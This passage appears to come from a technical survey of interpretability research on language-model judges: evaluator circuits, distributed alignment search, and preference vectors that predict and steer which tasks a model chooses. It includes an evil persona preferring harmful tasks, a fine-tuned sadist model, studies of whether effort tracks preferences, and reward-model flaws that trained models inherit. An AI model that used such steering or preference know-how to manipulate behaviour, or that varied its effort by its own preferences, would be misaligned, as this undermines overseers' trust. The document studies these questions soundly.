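The paper calls the evaluator modular in every model except Gemma 3 12B, mainly because removing it usually did less harm than removing random components. This is a weak test, because random removal reduced the two smallest models to guessing on the four-option clinical questions. Components can be essential to what a model knows even if removing them does less damage than that. The evaluator in Qwen2.5 7B counts as modular even though the model lost nine-tenths of its factual recall when it was removed.

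The random sets also came from anywhere outside the evaluator, including the earliest layers. Every later layer depends on the early ones, so removing an early MLP tends to do more harm than removing a late one. For Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy on the clinical questions after random removal had a standard deviation of 31 points, so removing some random pairs of MLPs barely changed accuracy, while removing others lowered it severely. Random sets from the same layers as the evaluator would be a fairer comparison.

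Deciding whether a claim is true is an evaluative judgement, yet Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better on true-or-false claims without its evaluator. This shows that the removal didn't simply break the model, but it also suggests that the evaluator handles fewer kinds of judgement than its name implies. In Gemma 3 12B, removing only the three shared heads lowered accuracy on the clinical questions from 79 to 63 per cent and left recall unchanged. These heads may help the model choose among options in the prompt, whatever the subject.

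The evidence that judgement collapses comes from a different intervention. Feldhus and colleagues replaced the values on the evaluator's edges, one edge after another, with values from the other prompt in the pair, whose text has the opposite verdict. Accuracy held at first and then fell sharply. This is good evidence that the edges carry something that separates the two texts, but it can't be compared directly with the effect that zeroing whole components has on knowledge.

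Zeroing neurons and replacing their values can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Yavuz (2026) found this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, where Qwen3 0.6B had to choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the 12 neurons the values they took on other questions also had almost no effect, because those values barely varied. The model needed the neurons' constant output, but that output did not identify the right city. A group of neurons can therefore pass a random-ablation control without carrying any information about the question.

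So the control shows at most that the two larger modular models, which lost only two or three MLPs, can handle most of the factual tests without them. That isn't enough to establish a module for judging.

### A direction learned from interventions

To find out what the shared components carry, Feldhus and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which earlier supplied one of the sentiment directions. A small network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* shows how it works. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

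h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. If h₁ stored the first input, copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would produce "true". But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees first makes its two coordinates equal to the inputs. Copying the first coordinate then gives the same state as a run on (1, 1), with a sum of 1.88, so the output is "true". DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent, comparing the output after each copy with the output the hypothesis predicts.

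Fitting a probe involves no interventions, so in the two-number judge, where only b affects the score, a probe can still rely on a. DAS would reject a, because copying it between essays leaves the score unchanged. But DAS would not single out b. Copying along a unit vector u = (u_a, u_b) from the good essay, (1, 1), into the poor one, (−1, −1), gives

b = −1 + 2(u_a + u_b)u_b

which equals 1, for a score of 7, whenever (u_a + u_b)u_b = 1. Both (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 satisfy this, so two directions 45 degrees apart pass the test perfectly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that DAS takes a good fit as sufficient evidence that the network implements the hypothesis. The search can also produce the patching illusion.

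A representation can fit a variable perfectly without encoding the concept the variable stands for. In a language model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a representation that matched a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the representation split into two parts that stored the two words, so it held what the model needed to work out the relation, not the relation itself. A representation that matches a "judgement" variable might likewise hold only the information needed to make the judgement.

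Feldhus and colleagues used Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that can also learn how many dimensions a variable needs, though they kept only one. They trained it on one of the shared heads in Gemma 3 12B, in layer 45, to find a direction along which copying the clean run's coordinate into the corrupted run would produce the clean run's rating. Moving along this direction on the lake sentences raised the rating from 3 to 4. In other tests, random rotations had almost no effect. However, the training target was the digit the model writes, and the head is in the third-last layer. A direction that merely promotes higher digits would meet this target just as well as one that carries an assessment.

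The method can also turn the direction into a score without human labels. On RewardBench, that score's rank correlation with the human labels was 0.003 to 0.022 higher than the written rating's in four of the five models. The expected rating, which needs no access to activations, had a higher correlation than the direction's score in four of the five.

### Moving a judgement between formats

Feldhus and colleagues tested the shared evaluator more directly by transferring its activations. They recorded the activations of the evaluator's components on prompts that the model had rated above 4, then wrote them into a run on a label prompt that would normally get the negative answer. If the components carry a judgement in a form that both formats share, the answer should change to "Yes", or to "entailment" on MultiNLI. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. An asterisk marks results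 from 26 pairs or fewer.

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| MultiNLI | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| STS-B | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Yelp | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| RewardBench | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

Qwen2.5 7B behaved as predicted. It never answered with a digit, so the transfer didn't just carry over the rating format. It would still be worth injecting activations from texts the model rated 1. If those also produced "Yes", the change would come from the rating prompt and not from the judgement.

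Elsewhere the transfer mostly failed, and 11 of the 24 results are below 10 per cent. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to the formatters, which they say respond to the transferred judgement in some cases but not others. MultiNLI has three labels, and in Gemma 3 27B the late components support all three fairly evenly, whereas on STS-B they strongly favour one label. They also found that steering works across tasks. For Qwen2.5 7B, they computed the average difference between high-rated and low-rated grammar prompts at the evaluator's components. Adding twice this difference to inference prompts raised the average rating from 2.75 to 4.94. On Gemma 3 12B, random vectors of the same length lowered ratings. So the components seem to carry a signal that several tasks share.

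However, the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. These models normally write "entailment" when one sentence follows from another, so the formatter can select one of three labels when it receives the model's own judgement. If it can't do so after a transfer, either the transferred activations differ from the ones it normally receives, or part of the judgement reaches it through components outside the evaluator.

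The steering results also suggest that the evaluator is partly specific to the format. The successful steering was between rating tasks. When Feldhus and colleagues computed the direction from yes-or-no prompts about similarity and added it to rating prompts about similarity, the average rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 3.40 to 2.74 in Gemma 3 12B. It barely moved in the two larger models and rose slightly in Llama, from 3.04 to 3.47. They take this as another sign of the split between evaluator and formatter, since the formatter turns a category into a number. But the rating formatter was running normally in this test and responded well to directions from other rating tasks, so the simpler explanation is that the yes-or-no direction differs from the rating direction.

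Transferring activations from label prompts into rating prompts gave similar results. The expected rating usually rose, but in 22 of the 24 combinations the written rating changed to 4 or 5 in fewer than 7 per cent of pairs. Even in Qwen2.5 7B, where the original transfer was nearly perfect, ratings for grammar fell from 2.29 to 1.65.

A variant of the two-number judge shows how circuits can overlap while the representations differ. Suppose one MLP writes an essay's quality to b when the prompt asks for a rating and to a when it asks for a yes-or-no answer, and each output stage reads only the number for its format. The MLP belongs to both circuits, and removing it destroys both kinds of verdict. But transferring its output from a rating prompt to a yes-or-no prompt changes only b, which the yes-or-no stage doesn't read. Intersecting the circuits would identify this MLP as a shared evaluator,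 although it represents the judgement differently in each format. Outside Qwen2.5 7B, this explanation fits the results at least as well as a stable judgement followed by unreliable formatting.

### Several circuits can fit one behaviour

The circuit a method finds may also be one of many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect alignments between the algorithms and the network's neurons, including some for each algorithm. In statistics, a model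 is identifiable if the data determine its parameters. By analogy, explanations like these are non-identifiable, because the standard tests don't single one out.

Widening the layers increased the number of explanations, and training a network on several tasks at once reduced it. A language model is far wider than these toy networks and is trained on far more tasks, so we can't tell from the toy results how many explanations to expect for a model acting as a judge.

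Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. The task was again to complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the book. After finding one circuit, they searched for a second, adding a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of all the edges in either. Each circuit gave the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off.

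That doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When Chen and colleagues switched off only the first, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about chance, even though more than nine-tenths of the second was still running. Either the second circuit needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the rest of the network interferes with it when left on. In both cases, a circuit that can do a task alone may not be what does it in the full model.

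Yavuz found that, in newer models, separate subsets of a small group of neurons can sometimes have the same effect on an answer. The questions took two steps, such as naming the villain opposed to the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone. This often changed the answer to that of the first step, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". The change rarely required all 12 neurons. When the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3 1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma 3 1B.

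Feldhus and colleagues retraced their circuits with other methods to address this problem. A variant that computes the gradients differently shared 42 per cent of edges and 54 per cent of components with the original, far more than chance. ACDC, an older method that tests edges by removing them one at a time, shared only 2 to 5 per cent of edges and 14 to 31 per cent of components, though it was tested on just ten pairs. The results agree fairly well that the middle and late layers matter, but much less on which connections do. Feldhus and colleagues also report that the evaluator found with a strict cut-off is always contained in the one found with a looser cut-off. The top 50 edges of any ranking are among its top 1,000, so the intersections must nest too, and this result is not evidence of stability.

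Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. A developer who can make a judge's ratings and yes-or-no verdicts agree by editing one circuit doesn't need to care that editing another would also have worked. Uniqueness does matter for determining whether a judge uses a concept, because a circuit that is sufficient for the verdict may not be the one that normally produces it.

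### Tracing a probe's reading

Circuit tracing usually starts from the model's score for its next token, but it can also start from a probe's score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, introduced concept-targeted attribution, a method for finding what in the model produces a probe's reading. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from a small number of active features. They then trace which features contributed to the probe's score, S = θ·h, where θ is the probe's direction and h is the residual stream at one layer.

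They motivate their method with a prompt that quotes an insult from a harassment report and continues "The platform", after which the model might well write "removed". Tracing the word "removed" may not reveal how the model recognised the insult. So for each prompt, they traced both the probe's score and the next token, and sorted the features into those that appeared in only one graph and those that appeared in both. The table shows the effect of removing each group of features from Gemma 2 2B. Each cell gives the probe's score and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the next token changed.

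| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and generating text depend on separate circuits that don't overlap causally. The columns for probe-only and token-only features support this, and the pattern for toxicity was the same in Llama 3.2 1B. But part of the contrast comes from how the features were selected, because attribution had already linked them to one output and not the other. The shared features affected both outputs. For truthfulness, removing them lowered the probe's score by 93 per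 cent and changed the next token in two-thirds of prompts, so the two circuits overlap substantially for that concept.

The traces can also help check what a probe detects. Two features in the first layer that respond to insults and slurs accounted for much of the toxicity probe's score. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably identifies film reviews in general. One of the main features for truthfulness responded to place names, and many of the false statements in the training data put a city in the wrong country. The same method could check whether a probe for essay quality relies on features that respond to length or formatting.

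The probe's circuit may not be separate from the model's output when the model is acting as a judge. In the harassment example, the model isn't asked whether the quotation is toxic, so its next word need not depend much on the answer, whereas a judge's next token is its verdict. Tracing a judge's score and a quality probe's reading on the same essay would show which features contribute to both. Replacing those features with their values from a worse essay would test whether the score depends on them.

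## A direction that predicts and controls which tasks a model chooses

A model choosing between two tasks applies its own standard, whereas the judges discussed so far applied one they were given, such as fluency or helpfulness. Gilg and colleagues looked for the representation behind such choices in two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B. They trained their probe on the model's own choices, so the labels were not based on a human standard.

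The probe reads the model's activations for a single task, presented without alternatives, and predicts how that task would fare against others. This set-up also ensures that the probe isn't just detecting a choice the model is about to announce, which the model must already encode.

### From choices to utilities

The choices come from prompts that contain two tasks in random order. The model picks one and does it. To summarise thousands of such choices, researchers fit one number per task, its utility μ. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early report on the same project, gives the formula as

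P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference into a probability. Two tasks with equal utilities give Φ(0) = 0.5.

Suppose the model picks a story over a proof 79 per cent of the time, and the proof over a spreadsheet 82 per cent of the time. Since Φ(0.8) = 0.79 and Φ(0.9) = 0.82, the utilities could be 1.7 for the story, 0.9 for the proof and 0 for the spreadsheet. The formula then predicts that the model will pick the story over the spreadsheet Φ(1.7) = 96 per cent of the time, even if it was never offered that pair. Only differences between utilities matter, so adding 5 to all three would not change the predictions. Because the formula covers untested pairs, most pairs don't need to be tested. The 10,000 tasks in the early report form nearly 50 million pairs, but it compared each task only about 15 times, mostly with tasks of similar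 estimated utility. Utilities fitted on repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

The method comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who let an option's appeal vary from one trial to the next. Each option x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

The simpler formula applies when the two variances add up to 1. If each variance is 2, a difference of 0.8 gives only Φ(0.4), or 66 per cent.

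Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing on a set of 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot. The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities described its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Linear probes on the activations for a single outcome could predict its utility, and in large models they did so almost as well as the fitted utilities allowed. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The results show that one ranking describes the choices and can be decoded from the activations, but a model could produce both results without using a ranking when it chooses.

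### Liking a task or recognising it

A model can represent ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. Gilg and colleagues define an evaluative representation as one of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. They study these representations partly out of concern for AI welfare, because some theories treat them as necessary, though not sufficient, for experiences that feel good or bad. They draw no conclusion about whether models have such experiences.

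They argue that an evaluative direction should predict what the model chooses, that a task's score along it should change when the model's preference for that task changes, and that steering along it should change the model's choice.

To test whether a direction could predict the model's choices, they fitted utilities to 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful prompts. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 of these tasks and call its weights the preference vector. The table gives the correlation between the probe's predictions and the utilities of other tasks, first for a random selection and then for topics left out of training.

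| Model | New tasks | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

A probe that had learned only which topics the model likes would do badly on new topics. As a further check, Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into a vector describing its content. This probe predicted the utilities less well than probes fitted to the models' own activations, and the gap was wider on new topics.

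The strength of this evidence depends on the encoder. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used a small one, which reached 0.35 on new topics, while Gemma's activations reached 0.82. Activations from the base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant, reached 0.63. After a reader objected that the encoder was too weak, a stronger one came close to the base model's score. A good description of a task therefore predicts Gemma's choices fairly well, and the evidence that its activations encode more than a description is the remaining gap between the stronger encoder and the assistant-trained model. That gap may exist only because assistant training teaches a model to gather information at the boundary between the user's turn and its own, where the probe reads it.

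The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen, as we would expect from the work on the Valence-Assent Axis. The text encoder did about as well at this, so the result is weak evidence that the vector is evaluative.

### Changing the preference but not the task

If the probe only read a description of the task, its reading should stay the same when the model's attitude to the task changes. To test this, Gilg and colleagues put sentences such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" in the prompt and measured how much the probe's reading for each task changed and how much the model's rate of choosing that task changed. On tasks about the subject in the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95 in both models.

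These prompts state the preference explicitly, so a feature that detected only whether the prompt praises the task's subject would also pass this test. Results from prompts with conflicting attitudes are harder to explain that way. When the prompt said that the model hates cheese and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese, the correlation was still 0.86. When the prompt praised one aspect of the task and disparaged the other, as in loving cheese and finding mathematics tedious, it was 0.88. Neither prompt specified how much weight to give each attitude, yet the probe tracked the model's overall preference.

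In another test, the researchers changed only one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, so that it expressed a dislike of some subject instead of a liking for it. They ranked 50 tasks by how much higher the probe scored them with the liking than with the dislike. The task on that subject came first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

For their best-known result, Gilg and colleagues used one prompt to tell the model that it was Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each on the same topic, and supplied replies that carried out the requests. They then read the probe's score at the end of each reply. The table gives the average score in Gemma for the harmful versions minus the average for the harmless ones.

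| Prompt | Preference vector | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil persona | +1.15 | −1.01 |

Both probes moved in the same direction, but only the preference vector changed sign. Instructions can still reverse the encoder's scores, as an order to lie did for true and false statements. A persona prompt alone does not always reverse the preference vector's scores. Under Aura, an AI character that believes it has experiences, the difference shrank without changing sign.

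The reversal shown in the table appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied reply. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the evil persona brought the difference closer to zero but did not reverse it. So the result that best distinguishes the preference vector from the text encoder comes from one model and one token position.

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the probe could predict the evil persona's choices. Across tasks, this persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the default Assistant's, so a probe that always predicted the Assistant's preferences should score about −0.15 on the persona. The probe trained only on the Assistant's choices scored +0.243 when applied to activations under the persona prompt. It also beat the corresponding baseline for every other persona, as did probes trained on the other personas.

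The positive figure is fragile, though, because a probe from a neighbouring layer and a different token scored −0.16 on the same character in the early report. The vector also transferred poorly when the persona came from training. After Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. In an earlier abstract, they called the representation "largely shared across personas", but in the current one they say that some preference information transfers.

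### From a nudge to nearly full control

The researchers steer a choice by adding the vector to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. The effect was much larger in the paper than in the early report.

| | *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* | Gilg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 300, all borderline | 150, balanced between harmful and harmless tasks |
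| Layer of the direction | 31 | 23 |
| Token the probe was trained on | Start of the model's turn | End of the user's turn |
| Strength, as a share of the activations' length | 3% | 6% |
| Effect | Choice shifts by about 17% | Probability of choosing the steered task goes from 0.01 to 0.99 |

The change of pairs can't explain the growth, because borderline choices should be the easiest to shift. Greater strength probably explains little of it, since in the early report the effect peaked at 3 per cent. The layer is the most likely cause, because when Gilg and colleagues tried 20 layers at equal strength, the effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26 and peaked at layer 23.

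The researchers picked layer 23 in a trial on 50 pairs, and raised the maximum strength from 5 to 6 per cent after seeing results on the 150 pairs. The endpoints are therefore exploratory, but that choice alone could hardly produce such a large swing, and random directions had no effect. Steering only one task had a weaker effect. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one down made the model avoid it, but pushing it up made the model only slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because the model already valued both highly.

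The probe predicts best at layer 32, nine layers after the layer where steering works best. An activation-patching experiment helps explain why. Suppose the model prefers a story to a proof, so it answers "Task A" when the story comes first and "Task B" when the story comes second. Gilg and colleagues copied the activation at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, from the prompt with the story second into the prompt with the story first. If that activation carries the choice, the model should now answer "Task B", even though Task B is the proof.

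Copying at a single layer almost never changed the answer up to layer 24. It changed the answer more than half the time from layer 28 to layer 34, and almost never from layer 35 on. The choice therefore seems to depend first on the tokens of the two tasks and then on the end-of-turn token, and by layer 35 the model has passed that information on. Steering the tasks' tokens at layer 32 is too late because the choice has already reached the end-of-turn token. By then the choice can be predicted well from that token, and the token stays informative well past layer 35, even though changing it there no longer affects the answer.

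The 0.99 and 0.867 figures come from different layers and slightly different vectors. Each probe is used for steering at the layer it was trained on, and probes from different layers point in nearly the same direction only from about layer 26 onward.

Gilg and colleagues also changed the tasks in the receiving prompt. With the original two tasks, copying flipped about 84 per cent of answers in this set. It flipped 75 per cent when the labels were changed to "Task 1" and "Task 2", and 31 per cent with two unrelated tasks. They infer that the end-of-turn token stores both the position of the chosen task and its identity. Position explains the flips well, but identity is harder to reconcile with them, because a signal for the story should have kept the model on the story. They call this evidence tentative. It shows where the choice is stored in an unsteered run, but because they copied whole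 activations, it doesn't show that the preference vector carries it.

The vector predicts task choices better in Qwen than in Gemma, but it barely steers them. In a pilot on ten pairs, the largest swing at any of six layers was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering raised it to at most 0.17. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and steering a single direction may work less well in such models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar mismatch between prediction and steering in Llama 3.1 8B with conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases raised the intended behaviour only from 0.132 to 0.156, while an average of several probes raised it to 0.530.

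### Compliance and salience

To test whether the vector makes the model comply with its persona prompt, Gilg and colleagues offered the evil persona one harmful and one harmless task. The persona chose whichever task they had steered upwards, whereas more compliance should have favoured the harmful task every time. The effect was almost as strong when the persona prompt came in an earlier turn.

This counts against a general push towards obedience, but the vector might still mark a task as the one the instructions call for. Adding it to the harmless task's tokens would then mark that task, and the model would choose it, as observed. The results on open questions also fit a compliance reading. Positive steering raised the evil persona's rated evilness from 3.14 to 4.9 and left the Assistant's at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, as we'd expect if the vector strengthened whatever role the prompt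 assigns. The probe's training prompts contained no persona, which favours the preference reading, but Gilg and colleagues accept that a compliance feature could still correlate with the Assistant's preferences.

The other possible explanation is salience. A reader of *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggested that the vector might represent how likely a task is to be the focus of the text that follows. The reply was that the probe scores each task alone, when the model isn't choosing between tasks. This counts against salience as an explanation of the probe's predictions, but not of steering, which is done while the model is choosing. Adding the vector to one task's tokens may just make that task more prominent to later layers.

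The early report has some evidence on this point from steering the model while it rated single tasks, with no second task competing for attention. Steering at the start of the model's turn moved the ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". A task's prominence doesn't easily explain that shift, but a tendency towards positive words would. Steering at the task's own tokens, which controlled choices in the later paper, had no noticeable effect on ratings, perhaps because layer 31 was again too late in the model.

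As with the Valence-Assent Axis, it would help to reverse the question and ask the model which task it would rather skip. The model should name the steered task less often if steering makes that task attractive, and more often if steering makes it prominent.

### Whether unsteered choices depend on the vector

Near-total control over a choice shows that the preference vector can influence the choice, but not that the model normally uses it to choose. Gilg and colleagues therefore also removed the vector from every token in Gemma and repeated the choices. The model chose as before on 98 to 99 per cent of pairs at every layer they tested, including layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices, with agreement between 75 and 96 per cent.

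They suggest the choice depends on so many other directions that the model can still make it without this one. They also consider that removing any one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, but removing random directions did more damage than removing this one, which counts against that explanation. It is unclear why the random removals did more damage. A random direction overlaps slightly with everything in the activations, including any coordinates with very large values, and that may be enough to disturb the model.

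Other directions carry much of the same information. When Gilg and colleagues projected out the vector and trained a new probe on what remained, this probe predicted utilities almost as well as the original on familiar topics but failed on new ones. Its direction tracked the preferences of prompted personas nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. Gemma may therefore resemble the two-number judge, which encoded quality twice and used only one copy, or it may use both copies even though one would be enough.

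The push may also be larger than the model's ordinary variation. Steering adds 6 per cent of an activation's length, more than four times the 1.4 per cent that a typical direction would account for in 5,376 dimensions. However, comparing the push with the natural differences between liked and disliked tasks would be a better guide.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, made that comparison for a related direction. Their models moved through a text maze in which a wind sometimes carried them to a tile that added 15 points or one that subtracted 15. In some runs the prompt announced the outcome three steps ahead. The researchers computed a direction separating good outcomes from bad ones, measured how far the announcement moved the activations along it, and added the same amount in runs without an announcement. In Qwen3 4B this changed 3.8 per cent of actions,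 compared with at most 1 per cent for other directions. The announcement itself changed about 41 per cent of actions when the outcome was bad and 24 per cent when it was good. Removing the direction reduced the difference between the actions that followed good and bad news only slightly, from 0.313 to 0.303. So the direction influences the model's actions, but the announcement acts mostly through something else.

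After reinforcement learning on the maze, removing such directions at three layers reduced the difference between the two sets of actions by 19 per cent, compared with 2 per cent before training. Li and colleagues also found that the direction represents more than the outcome. A direction computed from runs with an announcement worked much less well in runs without one, even when both kinds of run reported the same change in score.

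A representation of something as good or bad can also persist and affect a later choice. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write about visits to two places with meaningless names such as "Zone K7". They then ran each model on the finished text again, steering it towards positive or negative feeling during the passages about one zone, and switched the steering off before asking which zone it would continue in. The text was identical in all conditions, so the steering could affect the choice only through stored results that the model attends to at later tokens. More positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone. The effect was robust in five of seven models, but not in Gemma 3 27B, the model whose choices the preference vector controls so well.

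The effect was about as large when the text described another person's visit, which suggests that the models stored the valence as a property of the zone. In the OLMo 2 32B family, the effect was almost absent from the base model and appeared mainly during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These experiments show what an induced state can do, but not how much such states matter in ordinary choices.

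Berg and Kaiser cite Anthropic's 2026 study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evidence that directions for emotions predict and causally influence a model's preferences. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) challenges part of the evidence that these directions represent emotions. The Anthropic researchers derived the directions from stories written under a rule against naming the emotion. But a story about a desperate man still contains many words that usually occur near "desperate". Averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context, reproduced the decoding results on a new set of stories. This result weakens the claim about what the directions represent, but it doesn't test whether steering along them changes preferences.

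### Preferences beyond the choice itself

A preference measured by asking a model to choose may not affect anything else the model does. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute asked five frontier models which of 72 entities they preferred. The rankings were consistent across two ways of asking, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. They also predicted which of two entities a model would tell a user to donate to, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But the preference and donation questions are so alike that the models may have given the same answer twice.

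Performance followed preferences much less. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, but by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. On two sets of agentic tasks, which require a model to work through several steps with tools, no model did significantly better for entities it preferred. The agentic tests used only ten entities and five runs of each task, so they could have missed a small effect.

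In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a larger test of the same idea. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that the best entry would bring about some outcome. Other models compared the texts without seeing the promise. Texts written for an outcome the writer ranked high beat texts written for one it ranked low 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt explicitly appealed for effort, the models' texts won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could write better when prompted to.

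These studies examine outputs, so they don't test the preference vector itself, but they suggest that a direction can control which of two tasks a model chooses without affecting how well it does that task. *Value Leakage* (2026) suggests otherwise, since it found that how long models persist in an agentic task leading to a donation depends on who receives the money. Persistence is closer to task choice than essay quality is, because the model can continue or stop at every step.

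## Reward models, where part of the answer can be calculated

When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector, Gemma's choices hardly changed. It is hard to say why, because many layers lie between the vector and the choice. A feature's effect is easier to trace in a reward model, which usually multiplies its final activations by a fixed list of weights to produce a single number, the reward, rather than a score for every possible next token. Anyone who has the weights can calculate how much a feature adds to the reward at this last step. Developers train other models to earn high rewards, so those models can inherit a reward model's mistakes.

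### The last step as a sum

Let h be the final state at the last token of a response. The reward is

r = w·h + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Developers train the model on pairs of responses so that the one people preferred gets the higher reward. Only differences between rewards matter, so b cancels out of every comparison.

A sparse autoencoder writes the same state as

h = Σ f_i d_i + c + e

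where f_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its dictionary direction, c is a constant vector and e is the reconstruction error. Substituting this into the first formula gives

r = Σ f_i(w·d_i) + w·e + (w·c + b)

The term f_i(w·d_i) is the feature's direct contribution to the reward. Nadaf (2026) derives the same sum in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, and points out that w·d_i can be calculated without running the model. Many models normalise the final state before applying w, so for them h has to be the normalised state, or the contributions have to be rescaled for each response.

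The remainder, w·e, can be large even if the autoencoder reconstructs h well. Ordinary training penalises errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction, but only the component along w affects the reward. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds λ(w·h − w·ĥ)² to the autoencoder's training loss, where ĥ is the reconstruction of h.

Suppose an autoencoder finds three features that researchers name accuracy, length and hedging, and their w·d values are 0, 0.5 and −1. The table gives their activations on three pairs of answers, with the constant and the remainder set to zero.

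| Pair | Answer | Accuracy | Length | Hedging | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preferred by people | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | Rejected | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Preferred by people | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Rejected | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Preferred by people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Rejected | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy is higher in the preferred answer in all three pairs, so a probe for accuracy always picks the answer people preferred. But the accuracy direction is at right angles to w, so accuracy contributes nothing to the rewards. Length favours the preferred answer in only one pair, yet it determines which answer gets the higher reward in the first pair and in the third, which the reward model gets wrong.

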